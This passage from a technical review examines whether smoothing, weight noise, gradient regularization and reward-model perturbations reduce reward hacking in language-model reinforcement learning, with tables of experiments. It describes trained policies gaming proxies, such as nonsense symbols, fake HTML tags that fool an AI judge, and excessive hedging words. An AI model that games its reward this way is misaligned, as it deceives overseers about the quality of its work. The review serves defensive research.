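As in Smoothie, the policy can undo this smoothing by becoming less random. In *Data-Driven Exploration for a Class of Continuous-Time Indefinite Linear--Quadratic Reinforcement Learning Problems* (2025), a policy with a learned variance also becomes less random as its learning signal settles, but by design.

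A language model can raise its average reward from a fragile exploit by becoming more certain of each token. Suppose an exploit gives a reward of 3 but only works if 100 tokens are exactly right. A model that gives each of those tokens a probability of 99% completes the exploit 37% of the time, for an average reward of 1.1. If training raises the probability to 99.9%, the average rises to 2.7. A fixed perturbation kernel that changes each token with 1% probability would hold the average at 1.1 or less, however certain the model became. It would also cut the reward for a correct answer that needs 100 exact tokens by the same factor.

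An *entropy bonus* discourages the policy from becoming certain. It adds β times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the reward. The best policy under this objective chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(R/β). For the one-dimensional hill and spike on a line of length 20, with no reward elsewhere, this gives:

| β | Time on the spike | Time on the hill | Time elsewhere |
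|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 38% | 37% |
| 1.0 | 7% | 38% | 54% |

"On" means within three widths of the top. A policy that ignored the reward would spend 30% of its time on the hill, so the best of these settings is not much better than chance. With the bonus, the policy's preference for a peak grows in proportion to the peak's width but exponentially with its height. A weak bonus therefore leaves the policy on the spike, and a bonus strong enough to move it off makes it wander. Without any bonus, a policy trained on the smoothed reward with σ = 0.2 would settle at the top of the hill. It would stay there, earning the full raw reward of 1, if the trainer then switched the smoothing off and the policy explored only nearby.

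*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) gives a more favorable account of entropy. It proves that a policy trained with an entropy bonus is also optimal for a worst-case reward, chosen by an adversary who is penalized for departing from the original reward. The penalty depends on how many actions' rewards the adversary changes, and it rises exponentially with how much the adversary lowers them. The penalty is therefore small for slightly lowering a narrow spike but large for removing a tall one, which agrees with the table.

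*Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) also found in experiments that entropy bonuses were associated with greater robustness to noise in a policy's observations. The researchers trained ten policies at each of five entropy settings to control chaotic systems, then added the noise after training. The rewards in these tasks were not known to be flawed, so the experiment didn't test reward hacking.

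For language models, the usual KL penalty includes an entropy bonus. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(R/β). The penalty on an exploit therefore depends on how likely the reference policy was to write it, not on how much of it an edit would break. An exploit that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts, with a reward 2 higher than that of a common good answer, becomes more likely than that answer when β falls below about 0.14.

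## Does noise in the policy's weights reduce reward hacking?

Training a policy to tolerate small changes in its weights has reduced reward hacking in a few experiments with small language models. The clearest results come from gradient regularization, which makes one calculated change to the weights at each step. The evidence for random noise is a single experiment with two training prompts. Most other work on weight noise measured robustness, forgetting or the variety of a model's answers, with rewards that had no known flaws.

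### From weights to trajectories

A policy's weights determine the probability of every token it writes, so noise in the weights perturbs trajectories indirectly. The altered model writes a new answer from the start instead of editing a finished one, and a different early token can change everything after it.

*Evolution strategies* train a policy on the average reward of such altered copies:

J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)], with ε drawn from N(0, I)

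Here θ is the list of all the weights, and R(θ) is the average proxy reward of a policy with those weights. The formula is the smoothed reward S R with the weights in place of the trajectory. One step goes like this:

1. Draw N random vectors εₙ and make N copies of the model, with weights θ + σεₙ.
2. Let each copy answer the prompts, and record its reward Rₙ.
3. Convert the N rewards into advantages Zₙ, as GRPO does.
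4. Update the weights: θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ

Each update moves the weights toward noise that raised the reward and away from noise that lowered it. On average, this is gradient ascent on the smoothed reward, whose gradient is (1/σ) · E[R(θ + σε)ε], as in the proof of the certificates. The learning rate α includes the constants. Computing the update doesn't require differentiating the network or the scorer.

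The trainer fixes σ, so the policy can't reduce it as Smoothie does, but the policy can become insensitive to the noise. Suppose each copy always writes its most probable token. Noise then changes a token only if it makes another token more probable. If the most probable token leads by a large margin at every step, all the copies write the same exploit. Even an exploit that needs 100 exact tokens can therefore keep its full reward under noise in the weights.

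### Robustness in small networks

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, showed on two-dimensional toy problems how the noise scale σ changes what evolution strategies find. One reward was a smooth peak with a hole of zero reward at its center. With σ = 0.16, the search settled in the middle of the hole, which earned nothing itself, because most of the search's noisy copies landed on the ring around it. With σ = 0.002, the search settled at the edge of the hole, much as ordinary gradient ascent did. Another reward rose along a narrowing path. Ordinary gradient ascent reached the end, but with σ = 0.12 the search stopped partway and gave up a legitimate reward that needed precision.

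A later experiment compared networks of about 167,000 weights that made a simulated humanoid walk equally well. Networks trained with evolution strategies withstood noise in their weights much better than those trained with TRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or with a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm mutates weights in the same way but does not directly reward robustness, so the difference probably comes from averaging the reward over the noise. The experiment measured only robustness, not reward hacking.

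*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the update becomes the same as a finite-difference estimate of the gradient. Lehman and colleagues' result can also be right, because they compared evolution strategies with finite differences that use tiny steps. The proof uses random steps of the same scale σ, so its finite differences also measure the slope of the smoothed reward, and the smoothing depends on σ.

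### Short answers and nonsense symbols

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to language models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 noisy copies per step. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct answer, regardless of content. They trained the model on two questions, one of them "Solve: 3 + 5 =", and tested it on eight similar ones, sampling 20 answers to each.

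The table shows averages and standard deviations over four runs per setting. The reward is rescaled so that values near 1 are best, and the KL divergence is relative to the original model.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
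| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

With a weak KL penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies never did, although they had no KL penalty and reached similar rewards. The averages in the first two rows leave out the runs that hacked, so they cover fewer than four runs and may make GRPO look better than it was. Qiu and colleagues don't give the number of hacked runs. Evolution strategies had no hacks in eight runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true hacking rate as high as 31%.

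They suggest that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking because a hacked solution usually has no good solutions near it, so copies of it with noise added to the weights score badly. They also propose that noise in the weights smooths a jagged reward more generally, but acknowledge that direct evidence for this is still missing.

For "Solve: 3 + 5 =", any single character earns the full reward, so averaging over replacements of the exploit's nonsense symbol with other symbols would not lower its reward. If the exploit does have low-scoring neighbors, they must be in weight space, perhaps because a slightly altered model goes back to writing full sentences. Adding noise to the weights of a hacked GRPO model and measuring its reward would test this directly, but Qiu and colleagues report no such test.

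They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve smoothing. Under GRPO, the model samples each token at random, so it occasionally writes a nonsense symbol, receives a high reward, and learns to write more of them. In their version of evolution strategies, each noisy copy always writes its most probable token, so an improbable symbol appears only if the noise makes it the most probable. Evolution strategies may therefore have avoided the exploit because the copies never produced it.

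The training settings differed too. GRPO needed a relatively high learning rate and a weak KL penalty to reach rewards above 0.85. At two lower learning rates, its rewards stayed close to those of the original model. To isolate the effect of smoothing, an experimenter would have to vary σ while holding the decoding and the update size fixed.

### Follow-up work in 2026

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the hacking result. Researchers have compared evolution strategies with GRPO in other respects, and some of those results are relevant to Qiu and colleagues' explanation.

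Hoy, Wang and Pan trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks with correct answers in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026). On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, evolution strategies reached 75.1% accuracy after 100 steps and GRPO reached 74.5%. Qiu and colleagues had reported a much larger gap on the same puzzle with Qwen2.5-7B, 66.8% for evolution strategies and at most 54.2% for GRPO. The models differ, but Qiu and colleagues' GRPO runs may also have been weaker than they could have been.

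Evolution strategies also don't always keep KL divergence low. After training on Countdown alone, it was 0.21 for evolution strategies and 0.38 for GRPO. But when Hoy and colleagues trained on the four tasks in sequence, evolution strategies changed the model's behavior more than GRPO did on the tasks not being trained. Training on math shifted its chemistry answers by 0.62, against 0.01 for GRPO. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Hoy and colleagues cite similar forgetting in smaller models, reported by Abdi and colleagues in 2026.

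Most of the movement in the weights was a random walk. With d weights, T steps and N copies, the noise alone should move the weights a distance of about

α · √(dT/N)

For α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies, the predicted distance is 87, and the measured distance after the first task was 87.28. GRPO reached about the same accuracy but moved the weights by only 1.00.

The noise moves the weights very little in any particular direction. With σ = 0.0015, a typical noisy copy lies about 95 away from the current weights, but along any one fixed direction it moves by only about 0.0015, and GRPO's whole training run covered several hundred times that smaller distance. The noise therefore has little effect on an exploit that is narrow only along the direction in which GRPO moves, and can remove it only if random changes in billions of other directions also break it. The spike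 that was narrow in only one of 100 dimensions presented the same difficulty.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu and colleagues, reports much less forgetting within mathematics. Across three math benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost the ability to solve 24 problems after training with evolution strategies, while a publicly available model trained by reinforcement learning had lost 106. The model trained with evolution strategies also kept a wider variety of answers. This is evidence against the worry that weight noise mainly teaches a policy to be certain of every token, but the experiments contained no known exploit.

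### Gradient regularization

Another way to favor weights that tolerate change is to penalize steep slopes. *Gradient regularization* trains on

J(θ) − (γ/2) · ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J is now the ordinary average reward, ∇J its gradient with respect to the weights, and γ the strength of the penalty. Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Ackermann and colleagues estimate its effect from two gradients:

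1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights.
2. Take a small step of η·g in the opposite direction, which lowers the reward, and compute the gradient g′ there.
3. Restore the original weights and update them along g + (γ/η)(g′ − g).

If the slope hardly changes over the small step, g′ is almost equal to g and the update is nearly the ordinary one, but the correction is large when the slope changes quickly. The noise here is a single calculated perturbation instead of 30 random ones. In the math runs, writing the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and regularization lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

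The method adds little computation, partly because it reuses the same answers and rewards for both gradients. The altered model writes no answers, so the method never checks whether perturbed trajectories would still score well. When the altered model did write new answers, the best win rate on a summarization task was 53.0%, compared with 58.4% when the old ones were reused. The researchers attribute the lower win rate to noisier gradients, but they ran each setting only once.

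A gradient penalty also differs from smoothing in that it lowers the objective around an exploit but not at its peak, where the slope is zero. If the position on the line in the hill-and-spike example is the policy's only weight, a penalty with γ = 0.01 lowers the objective on the spike's flanks to about −4.9 but leaves it at 3 at the top, so in principle it would not move a policy already there. Smoothing with σ = 0.2 lowers the top to 0.73. In practice, however, gradients estimated from small batches never vanish completely, and they tend to stay larger on a sharp peak.

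### Hacking an AI judge

The strongest evidence of reduced hacking comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models using rewards from either a rule that checks the final answer or an AI judge that scores correctness from 1 to 5. The judge had 1.5 billion weights (1.5B) and was given the correct solution. Both setups also included a reward for format. The table gives true accuracy on test problems, with the 0.5B results averaged over three runs.

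| Regularization | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the 1.5B model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. In the 0.5B run that Ackermann and colleagues plot, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early. They saw the model fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient grew as the hacking began.

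Gradient regularization also helped when a rule checked the answers, so some of its advantage comes from better training in general. But for the 1.5B model, its lead over the KL penalty was 12.3 points with the judge and 3.3 with the rule, which suggests that it also reduced hacking. The size of the lead is less certain, because the KL penalty was not tuned for these tasks, while gradient regularization was also tried with a higher learning rate, which helped it. Even with gradient regularization, the 1.5B model did worse with the judge than with the rule and no regularization.

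They also describe two of their rule-based results as a kind of hacking. Without regularization, the 0.5B model focused on the format reward at the expense of correctness. On MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000 without regularization, but rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with gradient regularization. Those models still ended up better than they began, so these results would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

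### Hacking a learned reward model

On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold model. The table shows how often this model rated the trained policy's answers above reference answers.

| Regularization | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
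| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The improvements over the KL penalty are small except for the 3B model. All runs used early stopping based on the win rate, which limits how much damage reward hacking could do in any of them. The test would also miss exploits that fool GPT-4.1 Nano itself.

The 1.5B experiment was repeated from scratch with two other reward models. Gradient regularization did best with the two less accurate reward models, and reference resets did best with the most accurate one, 42.4% to 40.2%. This is what one would expect if gradient regularization mainly protects against errors in the reward, though three reward models is a small sample.

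### Reference resets

*Reference resets* keep the KL penalty but periodically replace its reference policy with the current one, every 200 steps in most of these experiments. They don't deliberately perturb the weights, but Ackermann and colleagues argue that they also favor flat maxima, because ordinary gradient descent tends to drift toward flatter regions once the reward has stopped rising.

A simpler explanation would be that resets just loosen the penalty. If training converges in each round, the policy after k rounds is proportional to

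π₁ · exp(kR/β)

where π₁ is the original policy. This is exactly the policy that a single round with penalty β/k would produce. In the experiments, the two did reach similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was higher with resets. On summaries of Reddit posts, resets raised the win rate of a model called Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty matched them. Lowering β gradually on an equivalent schedule helped but did not close the gap. For the largest Qwen model they tried, resets made no real difference (82.5% without and 82.0% with).

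Ackermann and colleagues also measured sharpness directly in these runs. At intervals, they added 32 different perturbations to Pythia's weights and recorded the largest drop in average reward. They also measured the reward model's loss on the policy's current answers, using a gold model to supply the correct preferences. After each reset, the gradient spiked and then fell, and sharpness and loss fell with it.

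This supports the link between flatness and reward accuracy, but time since the last reset could explain all three measurements. A second experiment, with a Qwen 0.5B model, is more convincing because it changed the regularization deliberately. Stronger gradient regularization led to a lower reward-model loss, in some runs below its value at the start of training. But a low loss doesn't rule out an exploit that raises every answer's score equally.

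### Sharp weights without hacking, and the reverse

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) combines GRPO with *sharpness-aware minimization*, which takes a short step in the direction that worsens the objective most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Ackermann and colleagues set γ and η equal in their math runs, which reduces their update to g′ alone. This makes their method almost the same as the one in *Flat-RLVR*, except that sharpness-aware minimization fixes the length of the step.

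Kim and colleagues trained on math problems with a verifier that checks the answer, then added random noise to the weights and measured how much the training loss rose. It rose by 0.4434 after ordinary GRPO and by 0.0598 after their method. Ordinary training can therefore end at a sharp point even when the verifier is reliable, so a trainer cannot conclude from sharpness alone that the policy is hacking.

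With 256 attempts per problem, the share of problems the flatter model solved at least once rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, while its accuracy on a single attempt fell slightly, from 15.6% to 15.2%. On a programming test, single-attempt accuracy fell from 56.7% to 54.5%. These results show more varied answers and some lost accuracy, but they don't measure reward hacking.

The post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* studies reward hacking by training GPT-2 small on a deliberately flawed reward for positive sentiment. Any text containing the word "Nietzsche" got 1.0, while ordinary text could earn only about 0.5. The proposed defense makes the model's most probable token less likely if its advantage is suspiciously large compared with that of randomly sampled tokens. The word appeared in 26% of outputs from 50 agents trained with the defense and 85% of outputs from 50 agents trained without it. Even with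 the defense, rewards rose into the hacking range toward the end of training. The method perturbs neither the weights nor the finished text, so these results are not evidence that weight noise reduces reward hacking.

The post also reports a test of sharpness on agents without the defense. The author changed the agents' weights along the direction in which the objective curves most. Very small changes affected hacking and non-hacking agents similarly, but larger ones lowered the hacking agents' objective much more. The difference was greatest when the author changed only the last layer. The non-hacking agents' objective barely changed, while the hacking agents' objective fell steeply when the weights moved one way.

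As with the nonsense symbols, the word earns its bonus wherever it appears in the text, so most edits to other tokens would leave the bonus unchanged. Weight noise might catch such an exploit where smoothing over token edits would not. But in this test, each repetition of the word added another 1.0 to the reward, without limit, so the hacking agents had far more reward to lose. Their reward peak might look steeper only because it was taller. Dividing each drop by the reward at the peak would show whether the peak was also narrower.

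## Does noise in the reward model reduce reward hacking?

Perturbing the reward model has reduced reward hacking in several experiments but has not eliminated it. The trainer keeps the trajectory fixed and checks whether its score holds up under small changes to the reward model. The most successful methods use the variation in these scores to decide how much to trust each one, because averaging them often produces nearly the original reward. None of these methods can detect a large error that every version of the reward model shares.

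### How far the last layer must move

A typical reward model is a large network with a linear last layer. The network turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers h, called *features*, and the last layer computes the score

r = w · h + b

A linear reward model multiplies each feature by a weight in w, sums the results, and adds a constant b. Suppose a trainer adds zero-mean Gaussian noise to w and averages the scores. Because the score is linear in w, the average is exactly the original score, so this smoothing has no effect.

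In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono and colleagues instead ask how far w would have to move before an answer's advantage changes sign. They assume that reward hacking often happens because a wrong sign makes training reinforce a bad answer. For Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the distance follows in four steps:

1. The advantage is the answer's score minus the group's average score. The constant b cancels, which leaves A = w · (h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average feature list.
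2. Moving w by δ changes the advantage by δ · (h − h̄).
3. Among all moves of length ε, the one that lowers a positive advantage most points directly against h − h̄. It lowers the advantage by ε‖h − h̄‖, where ‖h − h̄‖ is the distance between the answer's features and the average.
4. The advantage therefore reaches zero at a distance of

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The same distance applies to negative advantages. It is also a certified radius in the sense of randomized smoothing. When w has Gaussian noise of scale σ, the advantage keeps its sign with probability Φ(Δ/σ), and Cohen and colleagues' formula converts that probability into a radius of exactly Δ.

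Their method, SignCert-PO, replaces each advantage with the worst value it could take if w moved by up to ε:

new advantage = A · (1 − ε/Δ)

An answer with Δ far above ε keeps almost its full advantage. If Δ is below ε, the weight is negative, so training pushes the answer's probability in the opposite direction. The trainer resets ε for every batch so that a chosen share of the answers, such as 40%, falls below it.

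The table shows a made-up group of four answers with ε = 0.5.

| Answer | Advantage | Distance from average features | Δ | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | +0.5 |
| Exploit | +1.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.3 |
| Mediocre | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −1.50 | +0.3 |
| Bad | −2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | −1.0 |

The exploit had the highest advantage, but its features are unusual, so a small change to w would flip the advantage's sign. Training now makes the exploit less likely and the mediocre answer more likely, although the reward model scored that answer slightly below average. If the exploit's features were as close to the average as the good answer's, its Δ would be 1.2 and it would get the largest weight in the group.

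The certificate covers only changes to the last layer. Ono and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the distance for changes to all of the reward model's weights is never larger than the distance for the last layer alone, and it may be much smaller.

### Win rates against a gold model

Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with four other methods in gold-model tests. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the final policy's answers to reference answers. TL;DR is a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize. The ensemble averages three reward models and subtracts a penalty when they disagree. BSPO discourages answers unlike those the original policy would write, and AdvPO trains on a pessimistic estimate of the reward.

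| Task and model | Before | Dr. GRPO | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
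| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings and added almost no overhead per step. On AlpacaFarm, Dr. GRPO left both models worse than before training, while SignCert-PO improved them. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR, however, SignCert-PO did no better than Dr. GRPO, and BSPO beat both by more than 11 points.

The increase from 21.0% to 60.0% with Pythia 1B also overstates SignCert-PO's advantage. Dr. GRPO peaked at 55.8% during training and then declined, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. Most of the gap therefore comes from Dr. GRPO's late collapse, which someone with a gold reward model could also prevent by stopping training early. SignCert-PO still needs a large enough KL penalty to avoid collapse, since the gold reward collapsed under both methods when the penalty coefficient β was 0.001.

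The method is also sensitive to its main setting. With Pythia 1B, the win rate was 20.3% when 10% of the answers fell below ε and 60.0% when 40% did. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by gold-model win rate, which someone training without a gold model can't do. The best method also changed with the reward model. When they trained the Pythia 1B proxy on 20 times as much preference data, which caused it to overfit, Dr. GRPO had a win rate of 64.1% and SignCert-PO at most 56.1%.

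There is some direct evidence that SignCert-PO improves the training signal. Under Dr. GRPO, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 52.9% of comparisons between the policy's own answers, averaged over training, which is barely better than chance. Under SignCert-PO, they agreed on 62.8%.

But it may not work by catching exploits with unusual features, as it does in the example. In the Pythia 1B runs, answers with high and low weights were about equally far from the average features, but their advantages differed a lot in size. A version that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3%. That version would give the exploit in the example more weight than the good answer, so most of the gain probably comes from discounting or reversing updates on answers that the reward model scores near average.

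### Noise in the input embeddings

One of Ono and colleagues' tests comes closer to perturbing the trajectory. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. For 500 Reddit posts with eight summaries each, they added small Gaussian noise to the reward model's input embeddings. They drew ten noise samples and recorded how often each advantage kept its sign. This frequency had a rank correlation of 0.67 with Δ, where 1 would mean that both put the summaries in the same order. When they instead added noise to all of the reward model's weights, the correlation was 0.72.

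Answers with scores that are fragile under one kind of noise therefore tend to be fragile under the others, so experiments on the scorer are somewhat relevant to trajectory smoothing. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Small noise of any kind is unlikely to flip a large advantage, which alone could explain much of the correlation. The summaries also came from the policy before reinforcement learning, so they probably included few exploits. Finally, a slightly altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any token, whereas a token edit replaces one embedding with a quite different one.

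### Grouping answers that noise cannot tell apart

Reward models also give different scores to equally good answers, and GRPO turns those differences into advantages. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8, slightly more than Farah.

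They separate two qualities of a reward model r. Let u be an answer's true quality, which they assume comes in a few distinct levels, and let t be a tolerance below which a difference in reward counts as a tie:

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + t), given that u(a) > u(b)

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ t), given that u(a) = u(b)

A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and poor specificity. Suppose good answers are worth 1 and bad ones 0, and the reward model adds an error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Every good answer still outscores every bad one, but with a tolerance of t = 0, equally good answers practically never tie. Raising t helps only partly, because discriminative ability falls to 1 − t²/2 as specificity rises to t(2 − t), and their average is at most 5/6. Replacing every score above 0.5 with 1 and every other score with 0 makes both perfect.

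In practice, nobody knows where to put the thresholds, so Viswanathan and colleagues use noise to estimate which answers belong together:

1. Score each answer four times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the reward model's units, and calculate how much its score varies.
2. For every pair of answers, calculate the probability that their scores really differ by less than a chosen gap, assuming that the errors follow bell curves.
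3. Form groups in which this probability is above a chosen level for every pair.
4. Replace each answer's score with the rank of its group.

For Skywork V1, the gap is 10 and the required probability is 80%. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 2 and lie 3 apart, the probability is 99%, so the answers can share a group. If the scores lie 9 apart, the probability drops below the requirement, to 64%, so the answers can't be grouped. The method would probably put Farah and Sock in one group and Djokovic in another. This would remove the small lead that Sock, the wrong answer, has over Farah, but leave the much larger error between the two correct answers, Farah and Djokovic.

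The experiment tested four reward models on questions with several correct answers, using a tolerance of 10% of the spread in scores. "Averaged" means the average of four dropout scores, with no grouping.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability: raw | Averaged | Grouped | Specificity: raw | Averaged | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 42.2% | 52.5% |
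| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 44.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 94.7% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 32.0% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 93.6% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 34.8% | 56.0% |

Averaging lowered specificity slightly for three of the reward models and substantially for GRM. Grouping raised specificity for all four but somewhat reduced discriminative ability.

To study reward hacking directly, the researchers trained reward models on preferences that mostly favored following instructions but favored hedging words such as "possibly" in 10% or 20% of comparisons. With 20%, a policy trained on the raw scores hedged excessively, and its ability to follow instructions rose at first and then declined. By step 112, it was adding "possibly" throughout its answer to a riddle. A policy trained on the grouped scores hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions.

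Hedging is a broad exploit, because adding "possibly" almost anywhere in an answer can earn a bonus. Neither smoothing over trajectories nor random dropout in the reward model would remove that bonus. Grouping probably helped because the bonus was usually too small to lift an answer into a higher group. Grouping can therefore remove a small error like this one, but a bonus large enough to lift an answer into the next group would still increase its reward.

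Viswanathan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the four real reward models, with two KL penalties and three tests of math and instruction following. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they count the other 14 as level. In one of those 14, with Skywork V2, grouping lowered accuracy on the MATH test from 51.6% to 33.4%. They count this as level because the three runs varied enormously, and in one of them the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. Grouping also didn't always stop training from making the model worse. With GRM and the weaker KL penalty, it raised MATH accuracy from 39.5% to 45.9%, still below the 47.2% the model scored before training.

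### Omitting grading criteria at random

When an AI judge grades answers against a rubric, the trainer can perturb the rubric instead of the judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues remove a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. Within a step, all answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method adds no judge calls.

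They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o mini as the training judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8B model's gold score on the medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the average gold score over steps 400 to 600.

| Model | Medical: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
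|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout improved results in 11 of the 12 comparisons and left one unchanged, though each condition had only one run. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so the benefit is mainly a smaller decline after the peak. On the science benchmark, the 8B model lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. When 60% of the criteria were removed, the medical score was slightly worse than with no dropout.

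Dropout often fails to remove a requirement that appears in several criteria. If three criteria contain nearly the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* removes similar criteria as a unit, which raises the chance to 50%. It improved the gold score further in both subjects and at every model size.

The reason for these gains is less clear. Yang and colleagues prove that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, randomly removing criteria only multiplies the average advantage by a constant. Removal also adds noise, and it adds the most to answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With 50% dropout, both have an average advantage of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer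 and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra noise may slow learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion, but they offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

### Training several reward models

Adding noise to one reward model produces similar models. An *ensemble* of separately trained reward models can provide more varied errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models are unbiased, so that their errors cancel on average, the true reward of a policy trained on the average of n models approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of models therefore roughly halves the upper bound on how far the policy's true reward falls short of that value.

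*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that, in a small simulated environment, individual reward networks gave spuriously high rewards in situations missing from their training data, and new policies trained on those rewards sometimes failed. Averaging five networks lowered the spurious rewards, and the failures disappeared.

Language-model results are more mixed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles beat single reward models, but several kinds of reward hacking remained. In Ono and colleagues' experiments, the ensemble beat Dr. GRPO in both AlpacaFarm settings and lost to it in all four TL;DR settings. In one short summary, the policy trained on the ensemble repeated "help" twelve times. Using larger reward models in the ensemble did not improve the Pythia 1B result.

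An ensemble must also score every answer several times. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by fine-tuning several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different data orders and settings, and averaging their weights into a single model. When the weights are close together, this approximates averaging the models' scores. It can also do better when some training labels are wrong, because each model memorizes wrong labels in its own way and averaging the weights weakens what the models don't share.

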